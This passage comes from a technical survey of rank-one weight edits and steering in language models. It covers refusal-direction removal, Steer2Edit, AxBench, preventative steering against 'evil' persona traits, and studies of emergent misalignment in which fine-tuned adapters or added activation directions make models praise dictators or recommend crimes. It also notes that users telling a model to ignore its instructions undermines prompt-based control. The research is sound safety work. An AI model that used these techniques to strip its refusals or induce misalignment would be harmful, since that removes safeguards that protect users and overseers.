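| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 47% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 56% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 15% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | −4% | 89% |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 31% | 98% |

RLHF left both effects almost intact. Supervised fine-tuning undid most of the refusal edit, raising the average refusal rate to 61%. On average, 73% of the brevity effect survived fine-tuning, but the results varied by model. The three Llama models kept all of it, while Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between refusal and brevity to the training data, which contained some refusals but little that rewarded long answers. They did not vary the share of refusals, so this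 explanation remains untested.

The comparison between the two kinds of training is not a fair test because the datasets differed, and fine-tuning ran for more than twice as many steps with a learning rate ten times as high. RLHF may have preserved the effects simply because it changed the models less.

After the same RLHF, the unedited models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens and the edited models' averaged 59.4, so the edit was still responsible for most of the brevity. There is no such comparison for brevity after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the unedited models' average refusal rate to 94%, 33 points above the edited models' 61%. SOLAR's figure of −4% is misleading because fine-tuning also raised the unedited SOLAR model's refusal rate, from 60% to 79%. The edited one reached only 62%, so the edit still had some effect.

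### Behaviour returned while the edit stayed

Glass and colleagues found that refusals returned even though training restored little of the deleted part of the weights. They measured how strongly the edited matrices write along d. For a matrix W, this is the length of Wᵀd, which is zero after complete removal. Across all 20 training runs, training restored an average of 0.4% of the strength that the edit had removed. After fine-tuning on the refusal edits, the figure was 1.0%, although 69% of the behavioural effect had gone. Measured entry by entry, the training update cancelled an average of 0.09% of the edit and a maximum of 0.79%.

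Relative to the original weights, the training update along d was 2.9 times as large as the update along random directions. But in the models with complete removal, this update was nearly perpendicular to what the edit had deleted, with an average cosine of 0.071, so the matrices had begun to write a little along d again in response to different inputs.

These measurements show that a behaviour can return without the edit being reversed, but they are weaker evidence about how it returns. Training changed the weights by only 0.55% on average along a random direction, which is too little to restore a deleted direction, whatever the mechanism. A small change in weights can also have a large effect if it aligns well with the inputs. In thousands of dimensions, a typical input may have a cosine of only 0.02 with Wᵀd. A new vector perfectly aligned with the input, but one hundredth as long as the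 deleted one, would then write half as much along d as the deleted one did.

The model may therefore have learned to refuse through other directions, or it may again write along d for relevant inputs. Glass and colleagues favour the first explanation, citing earlier defences that trained models to keep refusing even when someone removes the refusal direction. They did not measure the component along d in the trained model's activations or remove d again to see whether refusals stop, either of which could help distinguish the explanations. Their weight measurements covered only the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices.

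An edit can remain intact in the weights without producing the intended behaviour, so anyone who releases an edited model needs to test the behaviour again after further training.

### A separate strength for every attention head and neuron

The strengths so far applied to whole layers. Steer2Edit, the method by Sun and colleagues that converts a steering vector into weight edits, sets them separately for every attention head and MLP neuron. For each layer's attention and MLP output, it starts with a difference in means v between answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not. Let d be v scaled to length 1. Let W be the part of the writing matrix that belongs to one head or neuron, which for a neuron is a single column. The update has the form

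ΔW = λ u kᵀ

where u and k have length 1. The edit should change the output only along d, so u = d. For the input direction, Sun and colleagues want the edit to add most on inputs for which the head or neuron already writes most along d. It originally writes d·Wh = (Wᵀd)·h, and the edit adds λ(k·h). They choose k to make the correlation between these two quantities as strong as possible. If k = Wᵀd/|Wᵀd|, the quantities are proportional, so the correlation is perfect. Substituting this gives

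ΔW = (λ/|Wᵀd|) d dᵀW

This is the scaling edit with a = −λ/|Wᵀd|, so each head or neuron gets its own multiple of d dᵀW. The result depends on choosing to follow the existing pattern of outputs. ROME instead minimises the disturbance to other inputs, which gives a different input direction.

The value of λ depends on the average output. Let μ be the mean input to the head or neuron, and let g be the cosine of the angle between v and Wμ. Steer2Edit chooses λ to maximise

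gλ − ρ(α|λ| + (1 − α)λ²/2)

where ρ and α are settings that limit the size and number of edits. For positive λ, the derivative is zero at λ = (g − ρα)/(ρ(1 − α)), which is a valid solution only if g is greater than ρα. The negative case is symmetrical, so

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0)/(ρ(1 − α))

For example, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 stays unedited.

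The edit amplifies heads whose average output points along d and weakens those whose average output points against it. The average shift λ(k·μ) is positive in both cases, so the average moves towards the behaviour. If λ is negative and |λ| exceeds |Wᵀd|, then a > 1 and the edit reverses the component instead of only weakening it.

### What Steer2Edit achieved

The clearest evidence for these choices comes from changing them one at a time, as in the results below for truthfulness in Llama-3-8B. The truthfulness score is the share of TruthfulQA questions for which the model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one. The other column is the average accuracy on arithmetic, programming and common-sense questions.

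| Version | Truthfulness (%) | Other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| Steer2Edit | 53.1 | 62.7 |
| Input direction set to the mean input μ | 50.4 | 25.3 |
| Input direction to which W responds most strongly | 39.6 | 65.1 |
| Dot product in place of the cosine g | 43.0 | 44.4 |
| No penalty on the number of edits | 58.0 | 0.0 |

Setting k to the mean input makes the push closer to constant, and this edit did far more damage here than the scaling edit. On Gemma-2-2B the two edits performed about equally well, so the scaling edit's advantage depends on the model.

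The last row also shows a weakness of the truthfulness score. A model that could no longer answer any of the other questions scored 58.0%, more than the successful edit. A model can therefore score higher by losing its preference for common false answers, without getting better at telling true from false. Steer2Edit preserved performance elsewhere, so wholesale damage is unlikely to explain its gain, but the score alone does not show that the model became more truthful.

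Sun and colleagues also used the method to shorten the written reasoning of models that work through a problem before answering. They report that, at equal accuracy, the reasoning was 12.2% shorter than with the best activation steering method they tested. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an edit cut the average length on a set of competition mathematics problems from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Such large cuts can reduce accuracy. Across four test sets, Steer2Edit averaged 3,467 tokens with 79.0% accuracy, while the version that used W's strongest input direction averaged 5,351 tokens with 88.0%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Steer2Edit scored 44.4% and the other version scored 67.5%.

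Most of the successful edits for truthfulness were in a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over many MLP neurons. Sun and colleagues conclude that different kinds of components encode these behaviours. However, the pattern shows where this method works, and as with fact editing, the behaviour itself may be located elsewhere.

Rank-one LoRA adapters trained only on the examples that showed each behaviour had little effect. Steer2Edit had an advantage in this comparison because its steering vectors also used the examples without the behaviour.

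### One direction or several

These methods rely on one direction being enough to control a behaviour. This is weaker than the claim that the model represents the behaviour with only one direction, which the false-refusal experiments contradict. In those experiments, removing one direction made models answer more safe requests while they still refused most harmful ones.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions it takes to control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared sets of one, two, three and five directions. They counted one direction as enough if adding it induced refusals, removing it suppressed them, and further directions helped little. By this standard, one direction was enough in both models for refusals that result from safety training. Different ways of estimating the direction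 gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Wang and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent refusal directions.

Removing any one of several directions can be enough to change a model's behavior. If a later layer responds only when two features are both present, removing either one stops the response. Distinct directions may also overlap with a common direction that later layers use. An intervention on a single direction can therefore succeed even when the representation has many.

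The results were different when the model refused because of an instruction to refuse everything. Even five directions did not give reliable control over these refusals. Removing them had little effect on Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent. Removing the directions that controlled safety refusals also did little to stop the instructed ones. The model apparently produces the two kinds of refusal in different ways, even though the outputs are similar.

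It is less clear what this result shows about the number of directions, because Wang and colleagues estimated them differently in the two cases. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones for safety refusals, but compared the text of refusing answers with the text of helpful answers for instructed refusals. The five directions may have failed because they captured the wording of a refusal rather than its cause, and a different estimate might succeed with fewer directions.

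The best direction may also vary between inputs. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that the activations for a concept form clusters, so a single average difference works poorly for some inputs. They report better control with a shift that depends on how close the activation is to each cluster. A rank-one edit to one matrix can't reproduce this, because the size of the shift it adds can vary between inputs but the direction can't.

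Evidence from the open models tested so far indicates that intervening on one direction is enough to control refusals that result from safety training. That direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, and it may not control refusals that have another cause.

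## Training the rank-one change: adapters and steering vectors compared

Most of the interventions so far start from a measured direction, such as a difference in means. Gradient descent can instead learn both vectors of a rank-one update from examples of the desired output. It can also learn a steering vector in the same way, so researchers can compare the update and the steering vector directly.

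### LoRA and its rank-one case

The standard method for training small weight updates comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. They wanted a cheaper way to adapt GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters make it expensive to store a separate fine-tuned copy for every task. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

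h = Wx + BAx

If B has r columns and A has r rows, the update BA has rank at most r. With r = 4 and updates only to the query and value matrices, the trained part of GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, while a full copy takes 350 gigabytes. Adding BA to the weight matrix W after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even for matrices with 12,288 dimensions.

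At rank one, B is a single column u and A is a single row kᵀ. The adapter then changes the layer's output by

Δh = u(k·x)

A rank-one adapter adds (k·x)u, which is a steering vector u multiplied by a number that depends on the input x. If k·x is 2, 0 and −1 for three tokens, the adapter adds 2u to the first, nothing to the second and −u to the third, whereas a trained steering vector v is added unchanged to all three.

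The gradients show how training sets the two vectors. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at one token. Then

- the gradient for u is the sum of (k·x)g over all tokens
- the gradient for k is the sum of (u·g)x over all tokens
- the gradient for a steering vector v, added at the same place, is the sum of g over all tokens

LoRA starts with u = 0 and a random k, so the adapter has no effect at first. The gradient for k is also zero, so the first step changes only u. Once u is nonzero, k moves towards inputs for which adding u lowers the loss. The gradient for a steering vector weights every token equally, while the gradient for u weights each token by the dot product of its input with k.

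### Representation fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, trained interventions on the activations instead of the weights. Their method grew out of experiments that test whether a model represents a concept in a certain subspace. These experiments replace an activation's component in the subspace with the component from a different input, then check whether the output changes accordingly. LoReFT, the main version of representation fine-tuning, replaces the component with a trained function of the activation itself:

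h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Here W is a small trained matrix separate from the model's own weights. LoReFT applies this change only at a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt.

On eight sets of common-sense questions, LLaMA-7B averaged 80.2% with LoReFT and 74.7% with LoRA, although LoReFT trained only about 1/27 as many parameters. The LoRA score came from earlier work, so the two methods' settings were not tuned in the same way.

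At rank one, R becomes dᵀ and W becomes wᵀ, which gives

h' = h + d(w·h + b − d·h)

Taking the dot product of both sides with d gives d·h' = w·h + b. The intervention therefore overwrites the component along d with w·h + b and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Several earlier operations are special cases:

| w | b | Result | Operation | Parameters that can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
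| 0 | 0 | h − (d·h)d | Ablation | Matrix |
| (1 − a)d | 0 | h − a(d·h)d | Scaling | Matrix |
| d | b | h + b d | Addition of b | Bias |
| 0 | c | h − (d·h)d + c d | Fixing the component at c | Matrix and bias |

The last column follows from applying the intervention to the output Mz of a layer that has a matrix M and no bias:

(I + d(w − d)ᵀ)Mz + b d

The first term is a new matrix multiplied by z. The second is a constant, which requires a bias unless the layer's inputs have a constant component that can serve as the bias.

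LEACE, the smallest edit that makes two class means equal, also has this form. Its d is the difference in class means, δ, scaled to length 1, and its w is perpendicular to d. In the earlier two-dimensional example, d = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1).

The formula also covers any rank-one update u(k·h), with or without a constant shift along u, if d = u/|u| and w = d + |u|k. LoReFT's form therefore doesn't limit what a rank-one intervention can do. Wu and colleagues also tested DiReFT, a version that doesn't require perpendicular rows or subtract Rh, and LLaMA-7B averaged 79.0% with it. The two versions can express the same interventions at any given rank, so the small gap between their scores must come from training.

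The table covers interventions on the output of one layer, but LoReFT acts on the whole residual stream. Wu and colleagues point out that the stream has no weights for LoRA to change. A down-projection can't reproduce an intervention that depends on the stream, because the down-projection takes neuron activations as input. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) identifies the output of a whole block as the most expressive place to intervene, because an intervention there can use both the stream's existing contents and the MLP's output. Simple linear steering before or after the MLP alone could not fully match the effect of weight updates.

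### When fine-tuning acts like steering

Any change to the weights changes the activations, so one can always describe fine-tuning as a shift in activations. *Why Steering Works* uses this fact to put weight updates and steering in one framework. The framework alone does not determine which shifts a given kind of update can produce.

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, a rank-one update to a value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction, whatever the data, while a rank-one update to a query or key matrix shifts it in a direction that depends on the context.

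To see why, consider one attention head at one token x. The head looks at tokens x₁, x₂, ... with attention weights p₁, p₂, ..., and writes

W_O W_V(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + ...)

Adding u kᵀ to W_V changes this by

W_O u (p₁ k·x₁ + p₂ k·x₂ + ...)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the shift always lies along W_O u. Adding u kᵀ to W_O instead gives a shift along u for the same reason. Neither update changes the attention weights in its own layer, so the argument doesn't depend on how the model computes them.

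Query updates do change the attention weights. In the linear attention that the proof assumes, pⱼ is simply the dot product of W_Q x and W_K xⱼ. Adding u kᵀ to W_Q changes pⱼ by (k·x)(u·W_K xⱼ), and the head's output changes by

(k·x)[(u·W_K x₁) W_O W_V x₁ + (u·W_K x₂) W_O W_V x₂ + ...]

When a query update changes a head's attention weights, the head's output shifts by a mixture of what the other tokens contribute. Suppose that, before weighting, the first token contributes (1, 0) and the second contributes (0, 1), and the update raises the first token's attention weight by 0.5 and lowers the second's by 0.5. The output then shifts by (0.5, −0.5). In a text where the second token contributes (1, 2) instead, the same change in weights shifts the output by (0, −1). The calculation for a key update is similar.

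The experiments agreed with the proof. Value and output updates produced shifts of exactly rank one, while query and key updates produced shifts spread over more directions and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When training could change all the attention matrices, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. Training all the matrices together therefore does more than produce a shift along one fixed direction.

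Standard transformers add further exceptions. A rank-one update to W_V can span several heads, each with its own attention weights. The shift is then a sum of one vector per head, in proportions that vary with the context, so its direction can vary too. The first matrix of an MLP feeds a nonlinear function φ. If its output is s before φ, a small update u kᵀ changes the neuron activations by about

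(k·x) φ'(s) ⊙ u

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Because φ'(s) depends on the input, so does the direction that reaches the stream. Of the matrices in a standard block, only the attention output matrix and the down-projection guarantee a fixed direction for every rank-one update. Even there, the size of the shift varies with k·x, while a steering vector's does not.

A shift that is constant at one point in the network can also vary with the input further on, so whether an intervention counts as a fixed direction depends on where one measures it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains that adding a vector to the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once. Adding a vector r only to the queries changes each attention score by a multiple of the dot product of r with that token's key. The model then attends to different tokens, and the resulting shift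 in the stream depends on what those tokens contain.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in much the same direction as a steering vector when the training data come from a steered model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), student models learned from number sequences that a steered model had generated. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations at the steered layer had shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector, with a similarity score above 0.5 for every trait. This happened even when the vector was random. When training could change all the weights, the score was lower but still above 0.3. These results don't show that ordinary training data lead to a similar shift.

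*From Weights to Activations* treats steering as a distinct form of adaptation because it is local, reversible and doesn't change the parameters. These differences in how people apply a change can matter in practice, even where steering and a weight change give mathematically identical outputs.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. They then tested how well each method made the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of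 the three grades.

They also tested how well each method detected a concept in text, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The scores below are averages over the two models and their layers.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
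| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, in which a single vector is trained both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. During training, the vector's dot products with the activations must indicate where the concept occurs, and they also determine how much of the vector is added. At test time, ReFT-r1 adds a fixed multiple of the vector, as steering with the difference in means does. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions without labels, and another model then describes each one in words.

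The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. This fits the earlier argument that a displacement is suited to adding and a probe to measuring. Both methods steered far worse than LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1, but better than the trained steering vector.

This ranking may not hold for other kinds of concepts, because the benchmark took its concepts from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, which often concern particular words rather than general behaviours. A difference in means works well for making a model refuse, but making it mention apple trees while it answers an unrelated question is a different task. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain the autoencoders' low score. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with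 a supervised procedure, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark.

### A better way to train one vector

The trained steering vector scored lowest in AxBench, which is surprising because training could have found any of the other single vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, that the training was at fault. They multiplied the vector by randomly chosen strengths during training, so that it would work across the range of strengths used for steering, and searched more thoroughly for good settings. With the same basic objective, predicting the text of answers that contain the concept, the trained vector averaged 0.65 on the same four sets of concepts.

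They then changed the objective. Reference-free preference steering (RePS) trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the intervention adds the vector v, the answer with the concept should become more likely than the other. The ordinary answer should win when the intervention instead removes v from the activation by

h' = h − max(h·v, 0) v/|v|²

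This is ablation, except that it leaves negative components unchanged. Training therefore optimizes one vector to induce the concept when added and suppress it when removed.

BiPO, an earlier method of this kind, kept the model close to its original preferences. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the method less effective when the model would almost never give the desired answer, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a programming question. BiPO's vectors scored at most 0.217 on the four Gemma-2 sets.

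The next table compares a single vector with LoRA and LoReFT, both of rank four and applied at four layers. "Standard" means the text-prediction objective.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| One vector, standard | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
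| One vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

LoRA and LoReFT beat the single vector in the smallest model, but the vector won by a wide margin in the two largest, even though it had fewer parameters. LoRA and LoReFT may be harder to train on so few examples, and Wu and colleagues say that a longer search for settings might improve both methods' scores, so the result is unlikely to mean that higher rank is harmful in itself. The scores also aren't comparable across all the models, because the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models wrote longer answers and had different training data.

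Prompting remained the best method for models with at least 9 billion parameters. It was also better at suppressing a concept under normal conditions, but it was unreliable when users told the model to ignore its instructions. In a test with 20 rules, the RePS vector had a suppression score of 0.870 on the 12-billion-parameter model. Prompting scored 0.427 with the instructions before the user's message and 0.171 with them after it. A user's message can't remove the vector, which is added directly to the activations.

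These comparisons all use a constant strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead trained rank-one interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt, computing the strength from each token's activation, as a rank-one adapter does. These interventions outperformed existing activation steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Prompting was still better on IFEval, a test of following more complex instructions, where a single direction could not represent everything the prompt did.

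### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Subtracting one set of weights from another gives a direction in weight space, just as subtracting one average activation from another gives a direction in activation space. *Editing models with task arithmetic* defined a "task vector" as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the task vector improves performance on the task, and researchers can also negate or combine task vectors.

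Contrastive weight steering, from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* at the 2026 conference ICLR, subtracts two fine-tunes from each other. One trains the model on answers that show a behaviour and the other on answers that show its opposite. If the two training runs change a matrix by Δ₊ and Δ₋, the edited matrix is

W' = W + m(Δ₊ − Δ₋)

A model generates the training data under a system prompt that tells it to show the trait or its opposite, and the training examples leave that prompt out. Subtracting one update from the other cancels what they have in common, such as adaptation to the style of the examples, just as a difference in means cancels the content shared by two sets of inputs.

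The result generally has a higher rank than its parts. With a rank-one adapter for each fine-tune, the difference is

u₊k₊ᵀ − u₋k₋ᵀ

which usually has rank two. It has rank one only if the two adapters share an output direction or an input direction, up to scale. With the same k, for example, it becomes (u₊ − u₋)kᵀ. Weight steering can therefore write one thing for some inputs and something else for others, which a single steering vector cannot do.

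The paper compared weight steering with activation steering on several behaviours and found that weight steering often generalised further before it damaged general abilities. On sycophancy tests unlike the training data, activation steering was weak, while weight steering was better at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. In another test, the researchers trained models never to refuse maths questions, then asked them harmful questions phrased as maths problems. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering based on the same refusal data did not.

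*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that activation steering also produced more answers that contradicted the model's written reasoning when the target was "evilness". The same weight direction can help monitor training. Its cosine similarity with the change in a model's weights usually showed whether the model had trained on data that cause emergent misalignment, without requiring a prompt that made the model misbehave.

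This is evidence that weight steering is more flexible, but not that weights are always the better place to intervene. The main comparison included only one activation method, which used difference-in-means vectors, and ReFT-r1's scores in AxBench show how much training can improve on those. The researchers measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and they did not test steering during training, which was sometimes more effective than steering afterwards in earlier work.

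### Adding a trait to prevent a model from learning it

The activation vectors in that comparison were persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure needs only a verbal description of the trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A language model answers questions with a prompt that asks for the trait, then with one that asks for its opposite, and a second model discards answers that don't fit. The target model processes both sets of answers, and the difference between its average activations on the two sets gives one vector per layer.

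Subtracting a trait's steering vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning on data that show the trait, then removes it when training ends. The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the shift needed to fit the data, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

As a one-dimensional example, let s be the amount of the trait that the model itself produces, m the amount that the added vector supplies, and t the total amount that best fits the data. If the loss is (s + m − t)²/2, gradient descent moves s in proportion to t − s − m and stops at s = t − m. Suppose t = 3 and s starts at 0. Without the vector, the initial push on s is 3, and s ends at 3. With m = 2, the initial push is 1, and s ends at 1, where it remains after the vector is removed. With m = 4, the initial push is −1, so training moves the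 model away from the trait even though the data display it.

Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two sets of "evil" answers, adding the vector at layer 20 with a strength of 2. A judge model scored how evil the resulting models were, from 0 to 100. The vector lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3 on the moderate data and from 91.7 to 33.3 on the more extreme data. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the effect in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%. This is expected from the example, because a vector perpendicular to the trait does not reduce the push along it.

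The example also implies that the method should weaken a trait a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an evil model on the extreme data, the final score was 61.0 points lower with the vector added during training than without it.

They then measured the push directly, as the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Training without the vector pushed activations towards the trait, but adding the vector reversed the push for all six traits and all four models tested. Forcing the sign of the gradient's component along the persona vector changed how much of the trait the model learned, as expected. However, removing that component only weakened the protection, so the reversed push only partly explains it.

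At strengths that protected the model, the vector also sometimes made the training data harder to predict. The usual explanation, that the vector merely supplies the change that training on the data would produce, suggests it should make them easier to predict. In the example, the loss at the start of training rises above its value without the vector once m exceeds 6, twice the target. By then the vector has overshot the target, and training moves the model back toward it.

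A related method, inoculation prompting, fits the usual explanation more closely. It adds a request for the trait to the training prompts and omits it afterwards. This lowered the loss on the trait data and moved the push close to zero instead of reversing it. It protected the original model about as well as the vector did on the extreme data, with a score of 31.6, but lowered the already evil model's score by only 0.7 points. On models that already had the trait, one fixed prompt worked somewhat better than a random choice of three, but still much less well than the vector.

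Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning harmless things. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters. Without the vector, 99.4% of the new models' text was in capitals, compared with 50.8% at a strength of 2. Strengths of 3 or more blocked nearly all of the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals.

### The second vector

A persona vector or a difference in means can supply the output direction d of a rank-one weight edit d kᵀ, but it doesn't determine the input direction k. Suppose d = (1, 0) and a layer receives the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1). With k = (1, 0), the edit adds 2d to the layer's output for the first input and nothing for the second. With k = (0, 1), it adds d for both, as a steering vector would. With k = (1, −2), it adds nothing for the first and −2d for the second.

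All three updates write along the same direction, but they would change a model's behaviour differently because each uses a different k, the vector that determines how strongly the edit acts on each input. A scaling edit takes k from the existing weights, LEACE takes it from the covariance of the data, and LoRA learns it from the loss. Someone who has found a direction for honesty still has to choose which inputs should trigger the edit, and how strongly.

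## Rank-one adapters that make a model broadly misaligned, from 2025

An update whose input direction is learned in training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training data. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied example. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

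Most later studies measure the effect as Betley and colleagues did. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, which excludes garbled text. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. In his own fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the security-course version 4.5–8.0%, so the original contrast between the two did not appear.

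In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which kinds they show. The percentages below are therefore comparable only within one study.

### One adapter is enough

The early misaligned models were awkward to study because they had 32 billion parameters and only 67% of their answers were coherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built better "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault they want to study. Their new training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. With these data, 99% of answers were coherent, and models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters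 became misaligned. Misalignment appeared in three model families, and also when training could change all the weights.

A single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it. Turner and colleagues also report a phase change, a point in training at which the adapter learns the direction it needs for misalignment. One way to look for such a point is to compare the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and five steps later, by taking the cosine between

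v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), it has turned through a right angle and the cosine is 0. A sudden rise above −1 therefore marks a turn.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this measurement with a rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice. The vector turned near step 200, but the turn did not match a change in the misalignment rate. Later in training, the vector kept turning back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. However, the misalignment rates came from a rank-32 fine-tune, so the mismatch is weak evidence about the rank-one case.

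### What nine numbers per token reveal

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used rank-one adapters to find out what a model had learned from fine-tuning. They trained nine of these adapters on bad medical advice in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each on the MLP down-projection of a different layer. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with 336 rank-32 adapters.

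Each of the nine adapters adds (k·x)u to the residual stream, so the nine values of k·x at a token describe everything the fine-tuning adds directly there. Soligo and colleagues treat each adapter as an if-then rule, with k as the condition and u as the consequence. If the model had learned only to give bad medical advice, one would expect a condition that detects medical text.

The researchers sorted the model's answers into four groups by whether they were aligned and whether they were medical. They obtained the medical answers by adding context such as "I am a doctor" to the test questions. They trained logistic regressions to distinguish pairs of groups using only the nine numbers. Accuracy was above 60% for every pair and highest, at 69%, for aligned versus misaligned medical answers. The numbers therefore contain only a little information about subject and alignment.

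The regression coefficients indicate which adapters supply that information. For this step, Soligo and colleagues kept only the tokens that most affected how far the fine-tuned model's predictions differed from the original's. Six adapters, in layers 15, 16, 17, 22, 28 and 29, helped separate misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical subjects. Two others, in layers 21 and 23, helped separate medical from non-medical misalignment, and the ninth belonged to neither group.

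Steering with each group of adapters gave stronger evidence than these modest accuracies. With the six general adapters, 52% of answers were misaligned, and none of the harmful ones were about medicine. With the two medical adapters, 75% were misaligned, and 7.7% of answers were bad medical advice. When Soligo and colleagues added the two medical adapters and subtracted the six general ones, misalignment fell to 13%, but 30% of answers discussed medicine. Without steering, 1% did, since none of the test questions mentioned medicine.

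The division between "medical" and "general" adapters is real but imperfect. The "medical" adapters caused more misalignment than the "general" ones, and about nine tenths of the misalignment they caused was unrelated to medicine. Their output directions seem to push the model towards both general misalignment and medicine, and the medical part becomes obvious only after subtracting the general part.

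### Extracting, adding and removing the direction

Soligo and colleagues also looked for misalignment in the activations. At each of the 48 layers, they computed the difference in mean activation between misaligned and aligned answers, averaging over all answer tokens.

Adding one of these vectors to the original chat model, at the layer it came from, produced misaligned answers when that layer was between 12 and 31. The middle layers had the strongest effect, with up to 50% of answers misaligned, well above the rate of the fine-tuned models.

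For the opposite test, they took directions from the nine-adapter model and ablated them:

| Model | Direction removed | Misaligned answers before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rank-one adapters, medical advice | Each layer's own direction | 11.25 | 0 |
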